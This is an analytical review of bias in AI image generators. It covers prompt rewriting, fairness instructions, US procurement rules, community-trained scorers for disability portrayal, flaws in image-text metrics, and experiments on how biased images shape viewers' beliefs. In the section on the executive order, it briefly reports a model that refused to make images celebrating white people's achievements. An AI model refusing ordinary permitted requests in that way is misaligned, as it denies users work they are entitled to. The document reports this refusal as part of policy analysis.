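| ALIGN | 0.26 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | −0.14 |

The pictures are identical in both columns, so the change must come from the country's name. The clothes may not be the reason for it, though, because pictures with traditional dress mostly show certain regions and may also contain more recognisable buildings or food. A cleaner test would compare two pictures of the same country, one with traditional dress and one without.

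Even so, a developer who generates several pictures and keeps the one with the best score could end up favouring costumes, and an auditor who relies on the score could count the costumes as a success.

### Adding fairness instructions

Rewriting a prompt can add a stereotype, so it can presumably also counteract one. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Away Stereotypes* with five generators and five occupations: CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. They compared a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", with a version that explicitly instructed the generator to show diversity. Each generator drew ten pictures per occupation with each version, about 500 in total, and at least two people labelled every picture.

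The table shows their results averaged over the five occupations and gives the distance from parity in percentage points. The racial shares exclude people whom the annotators put in categories rarer than Asian, Black and white.

| Generator | Women, before → after | Distance from parity, before → after | White people, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% → 72% | 22 → 30 | 4% → 16% |
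| Imagen 4.0 | 58% → 84% | 32 → 38 | 66% → 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% → 60% | 31 → 30 | 76% → 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% → 78% | 50 → 36 | 66% → 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% → 82% | 50 → 48 | 68% → 8% |

Across all five generators, the share of women rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from parity stayed at 37 points. The instructions mostly replaced one imbalance with another. Grok-2 drew only men as CEOs and software engineers before the instructions and only women after them. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from all-white nurses to all-Black nurses.

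With ten pictures per cell, small changes can't be distinguished from chance. A generator that drew men and women with equal probability would still be about 12 percentage points from parity on average. Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests, but chance can't plausibly explain a switch from ten men to ten women. The study can't establish how well fairness instructions work in general, since another wording might have done better.

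Such instructions overshoot because a generator that handles each request separately can't balance one picture against the others. A picture of one CEO can't be diverse by itself, and if the generator treats "diverse" as "not a white man", it will shift every picture in the same direction.

A rewriter can avoid this by choosing at random. Suppose a generator draws women in a share $w$ of its pictures when the prompt leaves gender open, and always obeys when the prompt states it. If the rewriter adds "woman" to a share $a$ of the open prompts and leaves the rest alone, the new share of women is

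$$a+(1-a)w.$$

In Gupta and Brown's audit, women made up 2% of the pilots that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew. To reach 50%, the rewriter would have to add "woman" to 49% of the prompts. But someone has to choose the target. The rewriter also has to detect which prompts leave gender open, or it will repeat Gemini's mistake.

### Correct, follow or disclose

Google and its critics agree that image generators should follow explicit requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for a white veterinarian should "absolutely" get one. The two sides disagree about what to do when the prompt doesn't specify such traits.

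People who want companies to correct the defaults argue that leaving them alone is also a choice. Raza and colleagues also want the defaults corrected, but conclude from their results that prompting alone is too unreliable and that developers need to change the models as well.

The opposing view is that a product should follow the prompt literally and add no social goals of its own. This would have prevented the Viking pictures if a hidden correction caused them. But the prompt "a pilot" doesn't specify a gender, so the training data would still determine which gender the generator draws. Applied consistently, this view would also stop rewriters from adding any other details about people, even to make the picture richer. For example, they couldn't add clothes to the prompt for the Saudi couple, which didn't mention any.

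Disclosure is a third option, which lets companies make either choice as long as users can find out about it. Showing the revised prompt is easy and a good start, but a single example reveals little about the overall policy. A user who sees "woman" added once can't tell whether the rewriter does this for 5% of pilots or for all of them. Even when nothing is added, the image may reflect a skewed default. Publishing the rewriter's instructions and any target shares would be much more useful, especially to auditors, who could then test the rewriter and the generator separately.

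### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Among its reasons, the order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and another that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements. It names no company and attributes the altered figures to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) above accuracy, whereas Raghavan described a correction that lacked exceptions.

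The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful when users seek facts, and to be neutral and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or similar documents.

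Although the order condemns DEI, its neutrality rule might allow an instruction to diversify people if users could easily read it. Hiding the instruction could violate the rule. The rule also covers only intentional judgments, so it would probably not apply to a rewriter that adds traditional dress by default. The order doesn't explain how an agency should tell a judgment from a default, and matching the people in images to the demographics of the workforce could count as either.

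It is also unclear how far the order applies to image products, even though its leading examples were images. The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts". An image generator alone doesn't meet this definition, though a prompt rewriter arguably does.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the official guidance from the White House budget office, partly fills this gap. Agencies that buy image tools must use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. For language models, they must always ask for the following:

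- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies may also ask for system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests and any changes made by a reseller. The instructions that control a prompt rewriter would most likely be in this optional group, so an agency could buy a product without seeing them. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

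Agencies have since written the principles into their purchasing rules with varying strictness. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, toughened its draft. The new version would have required contractors to ensure compliance, while an earlier one had asked only for "commercial efforts", according to the law firm Jenner & Block. After industry objected, the GSA dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" from the final clause, which calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The Pentagon kept the original principles. Its memo of 20 October describes compliance as mandatory and supplies model contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

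The GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", so it doesn't have to rely only on vendors' documents. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. If agencies apply these terms to products that rewrite prompts, they would learn much more from tests that record both the revised prompt and the picture than from tests that record only the picture.

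## Disabled people's organisations as judges of their own portrayal

Census figures give the share of people who are blind, but they don't help an auditor decide whether a picture of a blind person is a good one. In most audits, researchers, paid raters or a model make that judgment. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study by Microsoft Research and three partner institutions, three disability organisations made it. They represent blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict each organisation's ratings.

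### What generators draw when a prompt mentions disability

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, which found that image generators kept producing the same few stereotypes. The people in the pictures often looked sad, lonely or inactive, and their assistive devices were sometimes more prominent than the people themselves.

In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested what image generators draw when a prompt mentions disability but doesn't specify which kind. They had Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 each draw 100 pictures of "a person with a disability", and 100 each of a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They used CLIP to measure how similar the general pictures were to the specific ones.

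| Compared with "a person with a disability" | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Both generators' pictures of "a person with a disability" looked most like their pictures of people with a mobility impairment, and the effect was stronger in Stable Diffusion XL. The measure is indirect, because CLIP also responds to backgrounds and lighting. The prompts' wording may have contributed too, since "a person with a disability" is closer to "a person with mobility impairment" than to "a blind person". Counting wheelchairs in the 100 pictures made from the general prompt would be a simpler test. Still, the result fits earlier studies in which people examined the pictures directly.

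The right default is less clear. Many disabilities have no visible sign, so there is some reason for a generator to draw a wheelchair when it has to show a disability. The pictures are a problem mainly because almost all of them show one.

Tian and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion XL's and DALL·E 3's pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. One model answered questions about the mood of each picture and another classified the answers. By this measure, the overall mood was negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88% of DALL·E 3's. But when three people compared pairs of pictures, one from each generator, they chose DALL·E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgments. Tian and colleagues suggest that the automatic measure relied on faces and missed the dark rooms and isolated figures that DALL·E 3 often drew. The three raters didn't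 agree closely (a kappa of 0.27), and they had not been chosen for experience of disability. The result is weak evidence about which generator is worse, but a good reason not to rely on the automatic measure alone.

### Preferred representation

*Preferred representation* is how a community wants to be portrayed. A picture with no errors can still fail to match it. The Kenyan organisation of blind people wants braille displays to look right, but it also wants pictures to show blind students in education and blind adults at work, because many people in Kenya think educating blind children is pointless. The organisation's representative would highly rate a respectful picture of a blind pupil using a braille device among sighted classmates, even if the generator had drawn the device slightly wrong.

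Other preferences concern facts that an outsider would miss. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how the representative of the Kenyan short-stature organisation rated a picture of a woman at a blackboard as bad because she looked like a child in a uniform and was standing on a stool that would be easy to fall off. People of short stature use stools that fold up and have a second step, but an automatic check for "a stool" would have passed this picture.

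### From photographs to a scorer

The method has five steps:

1. *Library.* Each organisation collected about 400 photographs of its community, sorted by themes such as work, education and family. A designated community lead wrote down why each photograph was a good representation and marked up to five important people or objects in it. GPT-4o turned the photograph and the explanation into a prompt.
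2. *Generated images.* The researchers sampled 100 prompts per community and had three generators draw each one, for about 300 images. They deliberately chose generators of varying quality (Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo).
3. *Ratings.* The lead rated each image from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).
4. *Training.* The researchers used 70% of the ratings to train a small vision-language model, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, to predict the lead's rating from the image and its prompt. They used the rest to choose the best version. The result is a *Community Scorer*.
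5. *Test.* The researchers wrote 40 new prompts for blindness and 40 for dwarfism, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same three generators drew them. The leads rated 90 to 120 of these images per community, and the researchers compared their ratings with the scorer's.

The leads gave each image one overall rating because other formats had worked badly in early trials. When choosing between two images, they couldn't consistently say whether it was worse to make a disabled adult look like a child or to leave out the disability. They also found it hard to rate the portrayal separately from the image quality.

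### Two measures of agreement

Kendall's $\tau$ measures whether the scorer puts images in the same order as the lead. Take every possible pair of images, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the average for random scores. At 0.5, the two rankings agree on the order of three pairs out of four.

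Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also takes account of the ratings themselves. If $r_i$ is the lead's rating of image $i$ and $s_i$ is the scorer's, then

$$\text{QWK}=1-\frac{\frac1n\sum_i (r_i-s_i)^2}{\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (r_i-s_j)^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared disagreement, so confusing a 1 with a 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5. The denominator is the disagreement expected after shuffling the scorer's ratings among the images.

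$\tau$ and QWK can differ a lot. Suppose the lead rates three images 3, 2 and 1, and a lenient scorer rates them 5, 4 and 3. Both rank the images in the same order, so $\tau$ is 1. The average squared disagreement is 4, compared with 5.33 if the scores were paired at random, so QWK is only 0.25.

### How well the scorers agreed with the leads

The table shows some results on the test images. LLaVAScore uses a vision-language model to score how well an image matches its prompt. The untrained model is Phi-4 with the same instructions as the scorers but no training on the leads' ratings.

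| Method | Blind people, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore ($\tau$) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore ($\tau$) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Untrained model ($\tau$) | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer ($\tau$) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model (QWK) | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Community Scorer (QWK) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Each Community Scorer did better than every other method, and its lead over the untrained model was statistically significant for all three communities. Its lead over LLaVAScore was not significant for any of them after correction for multiple tests. The researchers attribute this to the small samples, which is plausible because the scorers did better than LLaVAScore in all three communities. But the abstract's claim that the scorers align "significantly better" than widely used metrics is too strong.

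The untrained model is also a weak baseline. It gave almost every image a 4 or 5, so it couldn't rank them well. Training may have helped partly by teaching it to use the whole scale.

The scorers may also have learned to recognise which generator made an image. The three generators differ in quality and appear in both the training and the test images, so a scorer could partly agree with the lead just by marking down images from the weakest generator. Comparing only images from the same generator would rule this out. Testing each scorer on another community's ratings would show how much of what it learned is specific to its own community.

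The blind community's lead rated some images again six months later, which let the researchers estimate how much agreement was possible. The two sets of ratings agreed at a QWK of 0.54, more than twice the scorer's 0.24. In several cases the lead had become stricter after noticing a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers see these changes as refined judgment rather than random noise. That may be right, but it also means the scorer learned from some ratings that the lead would now revise.

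One community supplied fewer than the intended 300 ratings, and the researchers call its scorer's performance unreliable. They don't name the community, so readers can't tell which column of the table to discount. They also report that performance levels off at around 300 ratings, but they collected few ratings beyond that number, so this is weak evidence that more ratings wouldn't help.

### Filtering out bad pictures

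The researchers also used the scorers as filters, keeping only images with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95–100% of the images, whatever their quality. The Community Scorers let through 20–50% of the images that the leads had rated 1 or 2, and 69–90% of those rated 4 or 5.

If half the images in a batch were bad, a filter that kept 35% of the bad images and 80% of the good ones would reduce the share of bad images to about 30%. That would help someone choosing among several pictures, but it isn't good enough for a product that shows every image that passes. The researchers compared the filter only with the untrained model, so the test doesn't show whether a filter based on LLaVAScore would have done nearly as well.

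### Why image-text scores miss bad portrayals

A respectful picture and a demeaning one can get the same CLIPScore if both match the prompt. The score can also measure the match incorrectly. Thieme and colleagues cite evidence that common metrics give too low a score to accurate pictures of assistive devices and too high a score to inaccurate ones, such as a braille display drawn as a sheet of paper.

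One likely cause is *prototypicality bias*, a preference for pictures that look typical even when they contradict the prompt. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested metrics for it with pairs of generated pictures, one correct but unusual and the other typical but wrong in a detail. If the prompt asks for an animal near exactly two bamboo stalks, the correct picture might show a penguin with two stalks, and the typical one might show a robin with three. A metric fails if it scores the wrong picture at least as high as the correct one.

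CLIPScore failed on 72% of the pairs and GPT-5 on 24%. The five human annotators always preferred the correct picture, but all of them were researchers or students with experience in machine learning.

A metric that couldn't detect the wrong detail and didn't score typical pictures higher would fail about half the time. CLIPScore failed on 72% of the pairs, which is good evidence that it scores typical pictures higher. Two other judges, VQAScore and GPT-4o, failed on somewhat more than 45%, which could be because they didn't detect the detail. GPT-5's failures on animals and objects seem to have been ties, because the average margin was 0.000.

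Some of the pairs show people. For a prompt about a poor person, the correct picture might show a poor American and the stereotyped one a poor Nigerian, with a wrong detail in the scene. VQAScore gave higher average scores to the correct pictures of animals and objects but to the stereotyped pictures of people. None of the categories involved disability. If CLIPScore is biased in the same way on disability, it may score a picture of a teacher of average height above one of a teacher of short stature, even when the prompt asks for short stature.

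Image-text scores also respond to words and layouts that shouldn't matter. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed captions without changing the picture. Adding "African" to a caption such as "There is a bed" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while adding "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%. The picture supported all three words equally, so the difference can't be a penalty for unsupported details. Scores from a judge based on GPT-5 followed the same order, with smaller differences.

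This affects comparisons between prompts, for example when an auditor asks whether a generator draws African and American classrooms equally well. It matters less when all the pictures come from the same prompt, because the word then shifts every score. Layout can also affect comparisons between pictures from the same prompt. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised scores by 7–9%, and flipping the picture vertically raised them by 6–8%. In 97% of the 480 pairs checked, most annotators preferred neither the original nor the altered version.

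These shifts are large compared with the differences between competing systems. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated two captioning systems whose average CLIPScores differed by 0.7%, moving the object reversed their ranking on about 36% of the images. They didn't report results for words such as "blind" or "dwarfism", so their results don't show whether those words also lower scores.

### One person rating for a community

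The most obvious objection to the method is that each Community Scorer imitates a single person. The researchers reply that the leads were rating on behalf of their communities, and had the authority to do so because they had spent about three months working out their community's priorities with its members. The lead for blind people in Kenya held a workshop with 16 people, then visited urban and rural schools and consulted more than 50 people about the photographs.

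This makes the leads much better informed than anonymous raters, but each consultation left people out. Thieme and colleagues report that the workshop for blind people had no rural members, and that the Kenyan short-stature organisation's 57 interviewees included no elderly people. The American organisation mainly consulted board members and committee chairs. Members discussed what good photographs should show, but only the leads rated the generated images. Having ten members rate the same 50 images would take little effort and would show how closely a lead's ratings match theirs.

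Not all of the organisations' members are disabled. The American organisation includes many relatives of average height, and the lead for blind people in Kenya counted sighted teachers as part of the community. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the same organisations manage their photographs, reports that two of the three leads belong to the disability community they represent. People with no sight also can't judge a picture directly. They would have to rely on a sighted person or on a written description, which may itself be biased, as audits of descriptions that mention disability have found.

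Communities also disagree internally. Some of the blind people at the workshop, all from Nairobi, worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they also saw that leaving out such pictures would exclude rural members. The lead proposed consulting rural members and looking for a compromise. On later visits he met many blind farmers, whom nobody had expected, and added farming as a theme.

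The library could include both views by adding photographs, but a rating has to be a single number. If urban members would give a picture of a blind farmer a 2 and rural members a 5, the scorer learns only the lead's rating. Thieme and colleagues accept that no form of participation is perfectly inclusive, and argue that the community should make such decisions instead of outside developers. Their argument is a good reason to prefer an organisation's lead to a researcher, but it doesn't justify having only one rater.

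The two organisations for people with dwarfism show why separate scorers make sense, since a single scorer for dwarfism would have had to ignore some of the differences between them. The Kenyan organisation emphasised education and professional achievement, while the American one put more weight on family, friendship and celebration. They also preferred different names, "people of short stature" and "people with dwarfism".

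### Images the leads never saw

Before the leads rated anything, the researchers removed images they considered offensive. These included violent or sexualised pictures, malformed bodies, pictures that left out the disability, and pictures with demeaning additions, such as a blindfold on a blind person or pointed ears on a person with dwarfism. They reran the prompt up to ten times to replace each one. If all ten attempts failed, they used one of them anyway, provided it wasn't violent or sexual. This may explain how some blindfolds still reached the lead.

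As a result, the ratings make the generators look better than they are, and the scorers were given few examples of the worst failures. The researchers accept this because they didn't want to make disabled people look at degrading pictures of people like them. They state that the scorers are not validated for detecting extreme harms.

The ethical argument is convincing, but the removal weakens the filtering test. In a real product, nobody would take out the worst pictures before they reached the scorer, so developers would need a second filter for those. The removal also meant that outside experts decided which pictures were beyond discussion, in a project meant to give such decisions to the communities.

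### Flattering pictures and typical ones

An organisation that campaigns for its members has reason to prefer pictures that improve how the public sees them. The organisations' leads chose photographs of a blind DJ, a politician of short stature and footballers during a game, often to counter a stereotype. If a generator were trained on their preferences, it might show successful disabled people far more often than those who are poor or out of work.

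The leads asked for more than flattering pictures. The American lead discussed "separation staring", when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. She was open to pictures of a more accepting world, but said she would feel validated if some generated images showed the staring, because it is part of her community's experience. In their ratings, the leads also gave much weight to realism, including correct body proportions and believable surroundings.

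The researchers answer that preferred representation is only one of several things to measure, and that a generator also needs separate tests of diversity and safety. Separate tests are especially important for the filter because it evaluates one picture at a time, so it could pass a hundred pictures of cheerful blind students who all look alike.

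## Whether biased generated images change what viewers believe

Audits measure what models produce, but whether biased output damages a group's standing also depends on how viewers react to it. If an image generator draws nearly all pilots as men, there are five steps from those pictures to social harm:

1. *Exposure.* People see enough of these pictures for the skew to reach them.
2. *Attention.* They take in the pilots' gender, even if they are looking for something else.
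3. *Belief change.* They come to think that more pilots are men, or that men make better pilots.
4. *Persistence.* The new belief outlasts the pictures.
5. *Behaviour.* It affects what they do, such as whom they hire or which careers they consider.

A demeaning picture can hurt the people it portrays even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. But the argument that generators spread stereotypes through society depends on all five steps in this chain, and experiments have mostly tested belief change.

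### Six pictures and a question

The most direct evidence comes from four preregistered experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025). The subjects were US residents who spoke English as their first language, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each subject looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each one, such as the pictured person's age and perceived race, and then estimated a percentage.

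| Experiment | Skewed set | Varied set | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Six white chefs, dietitians or journalists | One person from each of six racial groups | Share of people in the job who are white |
| Gender | Six male accountants, math scientists or tailors | Three men and three women | Share of people in the job who are men |
| Middle Eastern men | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair | Share who have beards |
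| Middle Eastern women | Six women with head coverings | Three with and three without | Share who wear head coverings |

For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. People who saw the varied sets gave less stereotyped estimates than this group in all four experiments. The skewed sets made estimates more stereotyped in three experiments but had no significant effect in the one on race. The paper's claim that skewed images increase racial bias therefore depends on the results for beards and head coverings.

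AlDahoul and colleagues report the direction and significance of these shifts in the text but show the averages only in a chart. If the groups who saw pictures also had about 135 members each, a difference had to be at least roughly a quarter of a standard deviation to be statistically significant.

Some participants read that AI had made the pictures, and others read that an artist had. The label made no significant difference, which AlDahoul and colleagues take as a sign that only the content matters. But an artist's pictures are invented too, so neither label gives viewers a reason to treat the pictures as evidence about real accountants. A better test would compare the AI label with one that said "photographs of working accountants".

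The skewed sets also differed in how realistic they were. The paper reports how often Stable Diffusion XL drew each group, so readers can calculate how often six random pictures would all show a white person or all show a man.

| Job | Share in generated pictures | Chance that all six match |
|---|---|---|
| Chef | 61% white | 5% |
| Journalist | 80% white | 26% |
| Dietitian | 88% white | 45% |
| Accountant | 91% men | 56% |
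| Math scientist | 96% men | 77% |
| Tailor | 99% men | 97% |

A user would often get six male tailors but rarely six white chefs. Even so, the all-white sets had no significant effect.

The study's design probably makes belief change easier to find than it would be elsewhere. Participants had to name the race or gender of the person in every picture and were then immediately asked about percentages. Many could have guessed the study's purpose, or used the pictures as a hint because they had no better information.

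A less stereotyped estimate can also be less accurate. If 80% of dietitians were white and a participant's estimate fell from 80% to 60%, this would count as a reduction in bias in the study, even though the original estimate was correct.

### Brief exposure

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a task that required less attention to each picture. Participants repeatedly saw photographs of six people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and clicked on the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion images of financial managers in sets of three, for 1.5 seconds per set, and repeated the photograph task. White men made up 85% of the generated pictures.

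In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% after participants saw AI-generated pictures. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%, so the pictures made a difference of about seven percentage points. Glickman and Sharot told participants that the pictures came from AI, but this evidently didn't prevent the effect. They replicated the effect in a follow-up experiment.

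This is good evidence that people pick up a skew from brief glances, but weaker evidence that their beliefs change, because the task forced participants to choose a face and gave them little information besides race and gender.

### Pictures compared with text

The best-known experiment on this question used search results instead of generated images. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 423 completed the task. One group searched Google Images for pictures of 22 occupations, another searched Google News for written descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

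The outcome, the strength of the association in either direction, was 0.06 higher in the image group than in the text or control groups, which hardly differed from each other. The pictures that participants chose were 0.42 more gendered than the texts on a similar scale, so a large difference in what people saw had only a small effect on what they reported. The difference between groups was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model", for example, was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

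Text had less effect than pictures partly because it can leave gender out, which a picture of a person seldom does. But pictures seemed to have more influence even when both the text and the picture were gendered. Participants' ratings had an average strength of 0.41 after they uploaded a gendered picture, compared with 0.35 after they uploaded a gendered text about the same occupations.

Smith and colleagues cite this study and an older one, also about image search, when they write that generated images could alter beliefs. The inference is plausible because viewers may not be able to tell a generated picture from a photograph. But people may reasonably treat Google results as information about the world, and may treat an image generator's output differently.

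### Automatic associations

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) tested for a change in viewers' implicit bias, which is deeper than a shift in their estimates. In three studies, 1,881 Americans tried what they thought was a prototype image generator. They picked prompts from a list that included 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and saw four pictures for each prompt. They counted how many looked like real photographs, a task that didn't draw attention to gender.

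They then took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words as fast as possible using two keys. In one part, words for men shared a key with words such as "genius", and in the other, words for women did. The score is

$$D=\frac{\bar t_{\text{women}}-\bar t_{\text{men}}}{\text{standard deviation of the response times}},$$

where $\bar t_{\text{women}}$ is the average response time when words for women share the key with words for brilliance, and $\bar t_{\text{men}}$ is the average when words for men do. A positive score means the participant links brilliance with men more readily than with women.

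| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects and animals | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four of four people match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four match | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| None match | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not increase the bias in the study by Sim and colleagues. By my calculation from the averages, the result for four matching pictures is compatible with a rise of at most about 0.05. Guilbeault and colleagues found a difference of 0.11 between their image and control groups on a similar test of how strongly people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. Sim and colleagues suggest that their participants already had the stereotype and saw too few pictures to strengthen it.

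Pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score in Study 1. In Study 2, the drop was barely significant compared with people who saw no pictures, and not significant compared with those who saw objects and animals. In Study 3, it disappeared. Sim and colleagues speculate that the political news of early 2025 had worn participants out, but chance is a simpler explanation. The average drop relative to the object-and-animal groups across the three studies is about 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero.

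The subgroup results are no firmer. In Study 1 the effect of the pictures depended on how often people used image generators but not on their age, while in Study 2 it depended on age but not on frequency of use.

Mucher and colleagues nevertheless cite this paper as showing that exposure to biased AI output "measurably increases implicit bias". It found no such increase.

The pictures also didn't change what participants in Study 1 said they believed about gender and brilliance. This doesn't contradict AlDahoul and colleagues' findings, because the two teams measured different beliefs. Someone who sees six male accountants may raise their estimate of what share of accountants are men without concluding that men are cleverer. There is fairly good evidence that pictures change viewers' estimates about what they show, but only weak evidence that they change wider beliefs about a group.

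### Descriptions instead of pictures

There is little evidence on whether captions change what people believe about social groups. None of these experiments gave people machine-written descriptions of pictures and then tested their beliefs. The texts in Guilbeault and colleagues' study came from news sites and described occupations, not pictures.

The closest evidence comes from tasks in which people see a model's judgements of faces. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw the answer of a model biased towards "more sad". Over many rounds, the share of participants' own first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50%, before they saw any of the model's answers, to 61% in the last block.

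Here the label did matter, as participants' bias grew less when they thought the model's answers came from another person. People may therefore trust a machine's judgement about a picture more than a person's, even if who drew a picture makes no difference to them. But the task did not involve social groups.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports four experiments involving gender. In each, participants first chose character traits for unfamiliar men and women on their own, then judged new faces with help from a simulated AI. In the first two experiments, the AI highlighted a pair of traits for each face. As the title indicates, stereotyped bias could grow or reverse. However, participants may have followed a suggestion that was still on the screen without changing their minds.

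Captions may affect blind users more than sighted users, because blind users can't compare the words with the picture. An experiment could test this by giving blind and sighted people the same captions, but with women's job titles left out for some participants, and then asking everyone about women in those jobs.

### Persistence and behaviour

AlDahoul and colleagues asked their question right after participants saw the pictures. Glickman and Sharot also measured choices after exposure and reported no later test. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the implicit test after three days and found that the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. They call their implicit results suggestive, because researchers dispute the test's reliability and its scores varied between their own studies. They report no such follow-up for their stronger result, the ratings of occupations.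 Sim and colleagues retested some participants from Study 1 about ten weeks later, but give the details only in an appendix.

Sim and colleagues also found that people who used image generators more often scored higher on sexism in Studies 1 and 2. They suggest this could reflect a long-term effect of stereotyped pictures, but note that it is only a correlation. Men scored higher on sexism than women in Study 1, so if men use generators more, that could explain some of the correlation.

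The most relevant evidence on behaviour again comes from image search. Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who had seen more stereotyped search results favoured men more in hiring decisions. For generated images, *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* examined which pictures people choose to use. Offering fewer stereotyped pictures led to less biased choices, but making people aware of the problem didn't stop them from picking stereotypes that seemed harmless. These choices matter because the pictures can reach new viewers. They don't show that beliefs changed, though, since people offered fewer stereotyped pictures would choose fewer of them even if their beliefs stayed the same.

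AlDahoul and colleagues also argue that stereotyped pictures could discourage people from entering some careers. Their experiments don't test this.

### A session and daily use

All these experiments assigned people to see particular pictures, so they can't show how much biased output people normally see. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, but it doesn't measure how often people view those images, and many presumably don't show anyone at work.

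The effect of generated pictures also depends on which pictures they replace. Suppose 60% of the pictures of accountants someone sees show men. If one in twenty is replaced by a generated picture, and 91% of the generated pictures show men, the overall share rises to about 62%. The skewed set in the experiment, by contrast, showed only men. The pictures being replaced can be skewed too, since Guilbeault and colleagues found that Google Images overrepresented men in occupations compared with US labour statistics.

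Other differences could make the effect of daily use larger. People may see such pictures for years, without a researcher explaining the purpose afterwards. Mucher and colleagues open their paper with a third grader who keeps asking for a picture of a lawyer and keeps getting white men. Children have seen few real lawyers, so the pictures could influence them more, but none of these experiments reports results for children.

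A field experiment could test most of the steps between biased image defaults and viewers' judgments of people. A company could randomly give some users of an image generator its normal defaults and others more balanced ones for several months, then ask both groups about the jobs shown in the images and have them rate fictional job applicants. The experiment would need many participants, because the difference in what the two groups saw would be much smaller than in a laboratory.
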